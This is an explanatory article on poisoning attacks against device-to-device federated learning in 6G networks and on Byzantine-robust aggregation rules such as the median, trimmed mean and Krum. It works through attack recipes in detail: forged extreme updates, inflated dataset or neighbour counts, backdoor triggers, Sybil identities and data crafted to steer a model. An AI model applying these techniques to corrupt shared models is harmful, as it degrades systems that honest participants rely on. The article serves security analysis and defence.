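# Poisoning attacks on federated learning between devices in 6G networks, and the limits of Byzantine-robust aggregation

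## How devices train a shared model over direct radio links

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many devices, which share model updates but keep their data to themselves. A phone or a car trains the model on its own data, sends out the updated model parameters, and gets back a version that combines its update with those from other devices. In device-to-device (D2D) federated learning, devices exchange these updates directly with others nearby over short radio links, with or without a server. Researchers propose it for 6G, the generation of mobile networks expected to follow 5G.

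The combined model is built from updates that participants supply, so a participant can change it by deliberately corrupting training data or updates. This is called poisoning. Since about 2017, computer scientists have worked on Byzantine-robust aggregation, which combines updates using rules that should bound the harm from a limited number of "Byzantine" devices, meaning devices that may send anything.

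### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights, written $w$. To train it, a device runs the model on a batch of its own examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If $F_k(w)$ is the average error on device $k$'s data and $\eta$ is a small step size, one step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w),$$

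where $\nabla F_k(w)$, the gradient, points in the direction in which the error grows fastest.

*Federated Learning for 6G Communications* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a cellular network would organise federated learning. Devices register with a nearby cloud server, which sends the current model to a random subset of them. Each device in the subset trains the model on its local dataset and uploads the result. The server combines the uploads and repeats the process with a new subset until the model stops improving or meets some other stopping rule.

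The standard way to combine the uploads is federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced in 2016. If device $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and the $K$ participating devices hold $n = \sum_k n_k$ between them, the next global model is

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^{t+1}.$$

If a phone with 300 photographs returns 0.8 for a weight and a phone with 100 returns 1.2, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.9. A real model repeats this for millions of weights. Some systems send gradients instead of weights, and "update" here means either. The two methods give the same result if every device takes only one step from the same starting point. Devices usually take many steps before they send anything, to limit communication, which Liu and colleagues treat as a critical bottleneck for federated learning in 6G.

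### The case against the server

In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (September 2026), Perin, Rossi and colleagues argue for a design with no server. Their work received funding from the European ROBUST-6G project. Part of their argument is that collecting data centrally takes too much capacity and energy, that remote analysis may come too late to stop an attack, and that operators, vendors and tenants who share a network will not all hand their data to one owner.

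Ordinary federated learning already keeps raw data on the devices, and a device can run a finished attack detector locally whichever machine did the averaging. The remaining arguments for direct links concern the drawbacks of an averaging server. Perin and colleagues call the server a possible communication bottleneck, a privacy-sensitive party, a target for attackers and a single point of failure, and they doubt that companies in a shared network would all trust the same one. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, add that a peer-to-peer network can keep working when some devices fail or leave.

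These arguments about reliability are reasonable, but they apply less to poisoning. Perin and colleagues also make them conditional on the learning process working with participants that are only partly trusted. Removing the server eliminates a valuable target, but also the only machine that received every update and could compare them.

### Direct links between devices

In an ordinary cellular call, two phones in the same room communicate through a base station. A sidelink connects them directly. 3GPP, the industry body that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, introduced sidelinks in Release 12 of its specifications for emergency services that might have no coverage, extended them to vehicles in Release 14, and rebuilt them on 5G radio in Release 16 (Fasihi and Mark, 2025, *Device-to-Device Communication in 5G/6G*).

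*Can NR-V2X Sidelink support A2A links?* (2026) explains that sidelink devices share a grid of time and frequency slots, which can be divided in two ways. In mode 1, the base station assigns slots to each device. In mode 2, the devices listen to the channel to find out which slots others have reserved, then choose their own, so they can communicate without network coverage.

Release 16 of the standard lets a device address one neighbour, a group, or everyone in range. A device that broadcasts a model update sends the same one to all its listeners, but over one-to-one links it can send each neighbour a different one. Lipford (2026), in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*, reports that Release 20 extends relaying for emergency services from a single hop to as many as two additional relay nodes. If learning traffic is relayed the same way, some updates will arrive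 through intermediaries.

Direct links also shift trust from the operator's equipment to the users' devices. Bitsikas and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications*, compared the 5G specifications clause by clause and found that they do not require authentication for some low-level control messages. An attacker could forge the feedback that tells a sender whether its message got through. They judged mode 2 particularly exposed. Better cryptography could close such gaps but would not stop poisoning, because a legitimate subscriber can send a false update over a secure connection.

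### Three ways to arrange the devices

The simplest arrangement is the star that Liu and colleagues describe, with clients around a central server. The server can read each client's update unless the system is designed to hide it, for example by having clients transmit simultaneously so that their radio signals add up in the air and the server receives only the sum.

A second arrangement groups devices into clusters under a base station. Suppose 100 devices form ten clusters of ten. The members of each cluster average their models over sidelink until the models are nearly identical, then one member uploads the result, and the base station averages the ten uploads. This cuts uplink traffic from 100 messages to ten, but the base station receives the other 90 devices' models only as part of an average that another device uploads.

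The last arrangement has no server at all. Each device trains for a while, exchanges models with its neighbours, and replaces its own model with a weighted average of what it has and what it received. This is gossip averaging. If $z_j$ is device $j$'s model after local training, $N_i$ is the set of device $i$'s neighbours and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$, then

$$w_i^{t+1} = W_{ii}\, z_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} W_{ij}\, z_j .$$

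The weights need some care. If every device simply took the mean of its neighbourhood, well-connected devices would end up with more say in the final model. The Metropolis weights correct for this. Writing $d_i$ for the number of neighbours that device $i$ has,

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)} \quad \text{for neighbours}, \qquad W_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \in N_i} W_{ij}.$$

A device can compute these weights from its own neighbour count and those of its neighbours, without a map of the network. Two neighbours always give each other the same weight, so a round of averaging leaves the network-wide mean unchanged. If the network is connected and no device trains between rounds, repeated averaging brings every device's model to that mean.

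In this example of one training step, device A has four neighbours: three cars (B, C and D) and a roadside unit (E) with nine links.

| Device | Number of neighbours | Value after local training | Weight A gives it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 1/(1+4) = 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | 1/(1+4) = 0.2 | 0.24 |
| D | 4 | 1.1 | 1/(1+4) = 0.2 | 0.22 |
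| E | 9 | 0.5 | 1/(1+9) = 0.1 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.97, which is A's new value. A can compare only five values, including its own, while a server with a thousand clients could check each update against 999 others.

Perin and colleagues write the neighbourhood step in a more general form:

$$w_k^{t+1} = (1-\rho)\, z_k + \rho\, \mathrm{RobAgg}(\{z_j\}).$$

Here $\rho$ sets how much weight a device gives its neighbours relative to itself, and RobAgg stands for whichever robust aggregation rule the designer picks. The formula reproduces the table exactly if RobAgg is an ordinary weighted mean, $\rho = 0.7$, and the weights are 2/7 each for B, C and D and 1/7 for E. They suggest that the weights could also reflect a neighbour's reliability, signs of anomaly in its updates, or its remaining energy. A defence could therefore be built into the weights, but this doesn't establish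 how well any particular defence would work.

### A plain average has no protection

Suppose four honest devices each send 1.0 and a fifth sends $x$. The mean is $(4 + x)/5$, so the fifth device can set the mean to any value $m$ by sending $x = 5m - 4$. It sends −4 for a mean of 0 and 496 for a mean of 100. Adding honest devices only means that it has to send a more extreme value. With 999 honest devices at 1.0, it has to send −999 for a mean of 0.

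An attacker can also shift the average without sending an extreme value, which might be noticed. Federated averaging weights each device by the size of its dataset, and the server may have to rely on the size the device reports. Suppose the four honest devices hold 100 examples each and the fifth claims 9,600. The fifth then has 96 per cent of the weight, so if it sends 0, an ordinary value, the average falls to 0.04.

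Gossip has the same weakness at every device. In the table above, A's new value is $0.92 + 0.1x$ if E sends $x$, so E can push A to 10 by sending 90.8. The small Metropolis weight reduces E's influence but does not cap it, and E can double that weight to 0.2 by claiming to have four neighbours when it has nine. E can also use a less extreme value if it sends it repeatedly. If E sends 5.0 in every round and ignores everything it receives, and the other devices only average, the whole connected network ends up at 5.0. Local training pulls the honest devices back towards their own data, so in a real run they would usually settle somewhere in between.

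### What the devices would learn, and why their data differ

Most of the tasks that Perin and colleagues propose concern network security, such as intrusion detection, traffic classification, and recognising a transmitter by the quirks of its signal. They also mention traffic forecasting as a use for low-power learning hardware. In 2020, Liu and colleagues gave more everyday examples, such as recommendations and next-word prediction on phones. Vehicle perception is another common proposal. Fasihi and Mark list cooperative perception, in which cars share what their sensors pick up, among the services that newer sidelink releases should support. Training a shared object detector over the same links would go beyond sharing sensor data.

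In all of these tasks, the local datasets differ. A car that spends the winter on mountain roads records snowploughs and lorries, while one driven in a city centre at night records cyclists and delivery vans. A phone whose owner writes in Catalan produces different text from one whose owner writes in English. Such data are called heterogeneous, or "non-IID", because the local datasets come from different probability distributions, so no single device's data represent the whole.

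A simple example shows this effect on the updates. Suppose the first car's error is $F_1(w) = w^2/2$, which is smallest at $w = 0$, and the second car's is $F_2(w) = (w-2)^2/2$, which is smallest at $w = 2$. The best shared model is $w = 1$. If both cars start there and take one gradient step with a step size of 0.5, the first moves to 0.5 and the second to 1.5. Their average is still 1, so the shared model remains at its best value, but the two honest updates point in opposite directions. A neighbour that receives both cannot tell from the numbers alone whether one of them is an attack.

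One response is to stop insisting on a single model. Perin and colleagues give an objective in which each device keeps its own and pays a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours:

$$\sum_{k} p_k F_k(w_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{(k,j)} a_{kj} \lVert w_k - w_j \rVert^2 .$$

The factor $p_k$ sets how much device $k$'s error counts, $a_{kj}$ is the strength of the link between devices $k$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily differences between linked models are penalised. At $\lambda = 0$ each device trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows the models become more similar. This suits the two cars, but it does not by itself protect against poisoning. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two models, so a neighbour's pull grows in proportion to that distance, and a malicious neighbour can make its pull arbitrarily strong by sending a model that is far enough away.

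### Where 6G stands

No commercial 6G network exists yet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, sets the requirements for 6G radio systems. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) reports that an expert group agreed on 20 draft performance requirements in February 2026 and sent them for approval to a meeting scheduled for 1 December. According to the timetable in Samsung Research's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, standards bodies will next submit candidate technologies, starting in February 2027, and final specifications are due by June 2030.

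3GPP is writing the detailed specifications in parallel. Lipford put 3GPP's study of the 6G radio layer at about 39 per cent complete in June 2026. 3GPP is expected to freeze the protocols for Release 21, the first release with binding 6G specifications, in December 2028 and the final interface definitions in March 2029. Companies are already building prototypes. Global Times' *6G declaration in Shanghai calls for unified global standards* (2026) reports that Chinese trials have reached system testing and that commercial deployment could become feasible around 2030.

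Experiments on poisoning in "6G" are therefore simulations. Typically one computer plays all the devices, splits a public dataset among them, and takes the links from a graph or a mathematical model of the radio channel. Bitsikas and Ranganathan noted in 2025 that researchers lacked accessible and reliable equipment for sidelink experiments even for 5G. Relying on simulation matters less for results about the arithmetic of a poisoned average, which is the same on any radio, than for results that involve how many neighbours a moving car has, how long they stay in range and how many of their updates arrive. Those numbers will depend on networks that nobody has built yet.

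## Who poisons a shared model, and with what powers

The roadside unit in the gossip example could spoil its neighbours' average by sending one absurd value, by sending a moderate one in every round, or by misreporting how many neighbours it had. These attacks require different kinds of access, and a defence against one may not work against another. A claim that a system resists poisoning therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker can do.

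### Corrupting data or corrupting updates

A car owner who labels pictures of cyclists as empty road is poisoning data. The car's unmodified software trains on the false labels and sends its neighbours an update computed as the protocol requires. An attacker who takes over the software can skip the training and send any numbers.

An attacker who takes over a device's software has more power than one who only falsifies its training data, but has to break into the device first. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to each input is 0 or 1. An attacker who controls the program can report a gradient of 50, whereas false training data can only make an honest program report 0 or 1.

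An attacker can also poison training data by radio, without owning or breaking into any participating device. Some proposed networks train a shared model to recognise idle spectrum from the signals that devices pick up. A nearby jammer can change those signals, so that honest devices train on false data and share harmful model updates. *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2024) singles out jamming as a particularly promising method for attackers.

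Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack on a shared obstacle detector makes it worse at recognising everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an attack can last a long time if the loss of accuracy is small, because an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85.

A backdoor makes the detector fail only on certain inputs, such as vehicles with a particular sticker, and ordinary tests won't reveal it. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as an added symbol, from semantic triggers that already occur in the data, such as a striped background.

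### What the attacker can see

In a system with a server, a client normally sees the global model in the rounds when the server selects that client, and never sees another client's update. In D2D learning, Feng and colleagues point out, devices exchange models directly, so each knows its neighbours' models as well as its own. A malicious car with four neighbours receives four separate models in every round and can shape its own update to resemble them.

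An attacker may also overhear updates that its neighbours send to each other. Anyone in range can pick up a sidelink broadcast, and a member of the group will usually hold the key to decrypt it. Individually encrypted one-to-one links would hide the contents. Feng and colleagues did not measure overhearing, so it is uncertain how much this adds to an attacker's knowledge.

A server can keep the aggregation rule secret, but without a server every device runs the rule, and anyone who reverse-engineers the app can read it. Metropolis weights also reveal part of the network's structure, because each device has to send its neighbours the number of links it has. An attacker could use these numbers to choose which devices to compromise.

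Knowledge is most useful to an attacker who can act on it during training. The car owner who mislabels cyclists before training starts cannot change the labels later, but someone who controls the car's software can watch the neighbours' models converge and change the attack in every round.

### Accomplices, false identities and inconsistent messages

Two malicious cars can agree to send the same moderately wrong value, so that each seems to confirm the other. The usual definition of a Byzantine device allows this collusion. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) also lets Byzantine devices read everything that honest devices exchange with the server.

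Collusion between real devices requires the attacker to obtain each one, but in a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many identities. A single laptop in a car park could present itself as six cars, so a device with four honest neighbours would count ten neighbours. Any rule that relies on an honest majority among the neighbours would then fail. The main defence is to check identities.

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, call the Sybil attack a particularly powerful threat in large networks, but their simulation barely tests it. Sybils are dangerous because many identities can each send an unremarkable update. In the simulation, a client assigned the "sybil" role instead adds a large perturbation to its own weights, which makes it a conspicuous lone attacker.

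D2D links also let an attacker send different values to different neighbours. Suppose the honest value is 1 and a malicious car has one-to-one links to A and B. It sends 3 to A and −1 to B. Their models move apart, and neither can detect this without comparing messages with the other. A client in the star arrangement cannot do this because it sends only to the server. It is also harder when the attacker has to broadcast its messages.

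### Malicious, broken or merely unusual

A camera with a cracked lens can produce updates as wrong as an attacker's. Boudou and colleagues count hardware failures as Byzantine, and a guarantee against Byzantine devices covers broken ones because it holds whatever messages they send. But experience with faults is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers, unlike broken cameras, can adjust their updates to pass a filter and coordinate with each other.

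An honest device, such as a car that spends the winter among snowploughs, can have unusual data. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that a filter based on distance may remove its updates. Removing them would be a mistake even if average accuracy did not visibly fall, because the other cars may lack data on snowploughs.

A server cannot infer a device's motive from the numbers it sends. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that a data poisoner can even hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every computation correctly. In tasks with no agreed right answer, such as content moderation, the poisoner can also insist that the data reflect its honest opinion.

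### When false data can match a forged update

Forging updates is at least as powerful as poisoning data, because a forger can train on the same false data and send the result. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a data poisoner can also achieve anything a forger can.

Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ keeps a model $\theta_n$ and a server maintains a common model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

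$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the error on user $n$'s data $D_n$ and the second term pulls each personal model towards the common one. The attacker wants $\rho$ to end up at a target value.

The proof starts from an attacker who sends forged gradients that converge to a fixed value $g$ and bring $\rho$ to the target. The attacker first replaces the forged gradients with a fixed personal model that produces the gradient $g$ at the target. For the squared penalty above, that model is the target minus $g/2\lambda$. The attacker then makes up a large set of inputs and labels them with this model. Software that follows the training protocol recovers approximately the same model from the made-up data, so $\rho$ ends up approximately at the target.

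Suppose each model is a single number, four honest users have plenty of data and personal models at 1, and the attacker wants $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0$ each honest user contributes a gradient of $-2\lambda$, so the attacker has to supply $g = 8\lambda$. This requires a personal model of $0 - 8\lambda/2\lambda = -4$, the same value that a malicious device had to send to pull a plain average of five down to 0. Instead of sending −4 directly, the attacker can fill its dataset with examples for which −4 is the best answer, without changing the software.

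The theorem needs several conditions:

- A user who supplies enough data must get back a model close to the one that labelled them, whatever the other users send. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.
- Each user's error function must be convex, which rules out separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The forged gradients must converge, and the learning rate must stay constant.
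- The attacker must be free to supply as much data as the attack needs.

Deep neural networks generally fail the first condition. Swapping two neurons and their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so the data do not determine a single set of weights. The theory still essentially applies to the last layer if the earlier layers are trained beforehand and fixed. A data poisoner must then also be able to generate inputs that the earlier layers turn into the required internal values.

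In an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues gave ten honest users 6,000 images each. One attacker with 2,000 made-up images made the shared model label 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on up to 9 as 0. The made-up images contained pixel values outside the normal range, which a basic check might catch. A version restricted to valid pixel values worked as well but needed far more data.

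The attack's success depended more on the penalty than on the route of attack. Replacing the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance capped the size of each user's gradient, and the forged-gradient attack failed. This matters for D2D learning because the personalised objective that Perin and colleagues propose for 6G also squares the distance between neighbours.

Boudou and colleagues later found that the two attackers differ in how much they can increase the sensitivity of a trained model's error to a change in one honest training example. If this sensitivity is low, performance on the training data should carry over to new data. With $f$ of $n$ devices misbehaving and convex errors, data poisoning increases the sensitivity by an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$ if the server uses a particular near-optimal aggregation rule. Under the same rule, the increase from Byzantine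 devices can be at least proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once $f$ reaches a third of $n$.

The first expression stays below 1 for any minority of attackers, while the second grows without limit as attackers approach half of the devices. For 49 attackers among 100 devices the values are 0.96 and 4.9, although unknown constants multiply both. In the proof, the Byzantine devices watch the traffic and change their behaviour when one honest example changes. A data poisoner cannot do that because it fixes its dataset in advance. When fewer than a third of the devices are Byzantine, the researchers have no strong lower bound for them, so they have not proved a gap for the small groups of attackers that seem most likely in practice.

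These results are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that false data can steer a simple model to parameters the attacker chooses, and Boudou and colleagues show that an attacker who can react during training may do worse damage on unseen data. Locking down the software in D2D learning would therefore remove some of the attacker's powers without making poisoning harmless.

### The dispute over realism

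Much of the research on poisoning assumes that attackers control 20 to 50 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, call this implausible for real services. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 per cent would take 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and break into phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a huge botnet, and anyone with such resources could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control up to 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and up to 0.01 per cent for forged updates.

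At those levels, even plain averaging was fairly robust in the simulations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent under data poisoning and to 82.9 per cent under forged updates. Forged updates did more harm on a dataset of shopping records, where accuracy fell from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent. Simple defences reduced the loss to at most one percentage point on every dataset. One of these, norm bounding, shrinks any update whose size exceeds a limit.

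Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of plain averaging to the server's random selection of clients. If a server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent are malicious, it picks a malicious one in about one round in 200. But they report that a single forged update is enough to stop a model trained by plain averaging from learning anything further. Their measure of damage is lenient because it uses the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that trained well for 199 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. This measure is reasonable if an operator keeps old copies of the model and can tell which is best, but identifying the best copy is harder for a phone with a small local dataset.

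D2D learning without a server has no such selection, so a device averages with every neighbour in every round. A malicious neighbour can therefore influence the device's model in each round while it stays in range. Cars change neighbours as they move, which spreads the exposure among them at a rate nobody controls.

A small share of malicious devices across the whole network can also be a much larger share of one device's neighbours. Suppose 0.1 per cent of all devices are malicious and each device has ten neighbours. If the malicious devices are scattered at random, about 99 per cent of neighbourhoods contain none. In nearly all the others, one neighbour in ten is malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 10 per cent impractically high, but at that share data poisoning worked against norm bounding in their experiments. An attacker targeting one junction or one factory also doesn't need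 to control millions of phones.

Their conclusion also assumes that a service already has adequate protection against Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates many false identities. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Farhadkhani and colleagues, replying to them directly, cite the billions of fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019 as evidence that such attacks are normal for online services. Much of the disagreement is over whether this protection can be assumed, which is still an open question for D2D networks because devices may need to admit neighbours while out of the operator's reach.

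Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks, separately. Every participant in these federations contributes in every round, as in gossip, but Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss forged updates as a practical threat because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A D2D neighbourhood is also small, and its devices also contribute in every round, but it lacks the contracts and professional maintenance.

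Because of the cost, attackers are unlikely to control a quarter of all phones, and experiments that assume this share across a whole network should justify it. But a particular device could still have many malicious neighbours. There is no commercial 6G network yet, so the rate of compromise can't be measured.

### "Federated poisoning attacks" in 6G surveys

Surveys of 6G security often list poisoning among the main threats, but they define the categories differently. Ferrag and colleagues' survey of edge learning divides attacks on machine learning into eight groups, including separate ones for poisoning, backdoor, Sybil and Byzantine attacks. A single attack could fit all four if the attacker used several identities to send forged updates that plant a backdoor.

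Among poisoning attacks, the survey lists a "federated poisoning attack", defined as falsifying training data in a decentralised setting to produce unwanted results, and adds that the attacker aims to change the learned parameters. The definition covers most of what this section describes, but does not specify what the attacker knows, how many devices it controls or whether it can send different messages to different neighbours.

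The experiments that the survey groups under this label use standard datasets, including handwritten digits, film reviews, faces and logged network traffic. These datasets are useful for testing learning algorithms, but the experiments do not test poisoning over 6G or D2D links. *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes poisoning in general terms and treats 6G as a direction for future research.

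In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023) trained an intrusion detector to sort traffic into 15 classes. Malicious clients relabelled normal traffic as attacks, and an edge server combined the updates by plain averaging. Although the title mentions 6G, the experiment had no radio model and no direct links between devices.

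The abstract reports that poisoning cut accuracy from 94.93 to 85.98 per cent when all clients had similar data, and from 94.18 to 30.04 per cent when their data were heterogeneous. Both figures come from runs in which seven of the ten participating clients were malicious. They also depend heavily on when training stopped, as the accuracy in the last four rounds shows:

| Clients' data | Malicious clients out of 10 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
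|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0 | 94.64% | 94.73% | 94.91% | 94.93% |
| Similar | 3 | 80.87% | 92.79% | 20.91% | 94.33% |
| Similar | 7 | 5.14% | 85.85% | 7.55% | 85.98% |
| Heterogeneous | 0 | 94.12% | 94.16% | 94.17% | 94.18% |
| Heterogeneous | 3 | 93.34% | 94.04% | 93.70% | 94.00% |
| Heterogeneous | 7 | 93.53% | 75.73% | 93.99% | 30.04% |

If training had stopped one round earlier, the run with seven malicious clients and heterogeneous data would have shown almost no damage, and the run with similar data would have ended at 7.55 per cent accuracy. With three malicious clients, both runs finished within a percentage point of normal accuracy, although the run with similar data had dropped to 20.91 per cent one round before the end. The experiment shows that false labels can make a plain average unstable, but it gives little basis for estimating how much harm a minority of attackers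 would do in a 6G network.

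## Robust aggregation rules and what each guarantees

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that one Byzantine device can dictate the result of any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, including a plain average. A robust aggregation rule instead makes an update's influence depend on how that update compares with the others.

Suppose four honest devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.3 for one weight of the model, and an attacker sends −20. The honest values average 1.0875, but the mean of all five is −3.13. Robust rules are designed to return a value near 1.0875. They differ in how they compute it, what assumptions they require and how large an error can remain.

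### Measuring a rule's worst error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined robustness by comparing a rule's output with the average that the honest devices would have produced on their own. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible list of updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ devices,

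$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. If $S$ is the honest group, the left side is the rule's squared error, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server cannot tell which devices are honest. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ may depend on the rule, on $n$ and on $f$, but not on what the attackers send. A plain mean has no finite $\kappa$, because an attacker can increase the left side without limit while the right side stays the same.

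The variance of the four honest values above is about 0.023. The trimmed mean has $\kappa = 2.67$ for one attacker among five, so it can miss the honest average by at most $\sqrt{2.67 \times 0.023} \approx 0.25$, whatever the attacker sends. This limit scales with the spread of the honest values. It would be 2.5 if they lay ten times as far apart, and zero if they were identical, so the rule would then have to return exactly that value. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) describes a matching pattern in practice, with robust rules effective on homogeneous data and much weaker on heterogeneous data.

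No rule can meet the definition once half the devices are Byzantine. Suppose three of six devices send 0 and the other three send 1. If the devices sending 0 are the honest ones, they agree perfectly, so the right side of the definition is zero and the rule has to return 0. By the same argument, it has to return 1 if the other three are honest. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so no rule can satisfy both. Allouah and colleagues prove in general that $n$ must exceed $2f$, which means fewer than half the devices can be Byzantine even if a trusted server receives every update.

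A minority of attackers also causes some unavoidable error. Suppose that four of five devices send 0, one sends 1, and at most one is Byzantine. The rule has to return 0, because the zeros may be the four honest devices. But the attacker may be one of the devices that sent 0, and the 1 may come from an honest car that has seen unusual roads. The honest average is then 0.25 and the variance is 3/16, so $\kappa$ has to be at least $0.25^2 / (3/16) = 1/3$. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives a floor of

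$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

Allouah and colleagues also show how this error affects training. They consider gradient descent with a server, in which each honest device computes its gradient on its whole dataset. After $T$ steps, the server can pick out a model $\hat{w}$ that satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla F_H(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F_H(w_0) - F^*)}{T}.$$

Here $F_H$ is the honest devices' average error, $w_0$ is the starting model, $F^*$ is the lowest value $F_H$ can approach, $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes, and $G^2$ caps the variance of the honest gradients. Longer training shrinks the second term but not the first, so the attackers' influence persists when the data is heterogeneous. A better rule can reduce this influence only so far, because no algorithm can guarantee less than some constant times $G^2 f/n$.

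A small gradient means only that training has reached a flat region of the loss, where a neural network can still perform poorly. The bound also applies to the average error, so it does not guarantee correct outputs on the few inputs that carry a backdoor trigger.

### Sorting each weight separately

For each model weight, the coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values the devices sent and returns the middle one. In the example it returns 1.0, and it would still return 1.0 if the attacker sent −20 million. If the attacker sent +20, the median would be 1.15. The attacker can therefore choose any result between 1.0 and 1.15 but nothing outside that range.

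The trimmed mean removes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops −20 and the honest 1.3, leaving an average of 1.02. Unlike the median, it requires someone to set $f$ in advance, and setting it too low can badly distort the result. If a second attacker also sent −20 and $f$ were still 1, one −20 would remain and the average would be −4.24.

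The trimmed mean makes better use of honest values that disagree. Suppose that 500 honest devices send −1, another 500 send 1, and a single attacker sends 1. The honest average is 0, but the median is 1, so one device among 1,001 has moved the result by a full unit. The trimmed mean with $f=1$ returns 0.001. The proved coefficients reflect this difference. Allouah and colleagues obtain

$$\kappa_{\text{trimmed}} = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right), \qquad \kappa_{\text{median}} = 4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 .$$

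As the share of attackers approaches zero, the first expression also approaches zero, while the second approaches 4. The median's coefficient is provably at least 1/3 whenever there is at least one attacker.

Both rules require little computation. For a model with $d$ weights, the work grows in proportion to $dn$ for the median and $dn \log n$ for the trimmed mean.

Treating each weight separately can produce a model that resembles none of the updates. If three devices send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), although each device sent a 1 for one of the weights. The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a single point and returning the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In this example it returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the mean. For single numbers it is the same as the ordinary median, so it returns 1.0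 in the running example. Its proved coefficient is the same as the coordinate-wise median's. A computer usually has to approximate the geometric median iteratively, and greater precision takes more computation.

### Choosing whole updates

Another approach is to select one of the updates that the devices sent. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two attackers can defeat the obvious version of this, which selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. That update is always the one nearest the mean, so one attacker can send an extreme value that shifts the mean, and the other can send a value at the shifted mean. In the example, the rule would select the update of an accomplice who sent −3.13.

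Their rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It ignores distant updates when it scores each candidate. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and Krum returns the update with the lowest score. With five updates and one attacker, each update needs two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
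| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.15 | 0.0725 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.15 | 0.0325 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 and 1.3 | 0.0450 |
| 1.3 | 1.15 and 1.0 | 0.1125 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 877.81 |

Krum therefore picks 1.0. Its original guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, so it needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. The version that Allouah and colleagues analyse counts one more neighbour, works for any $f$ below $n/2$, and would pick 1.15 here.

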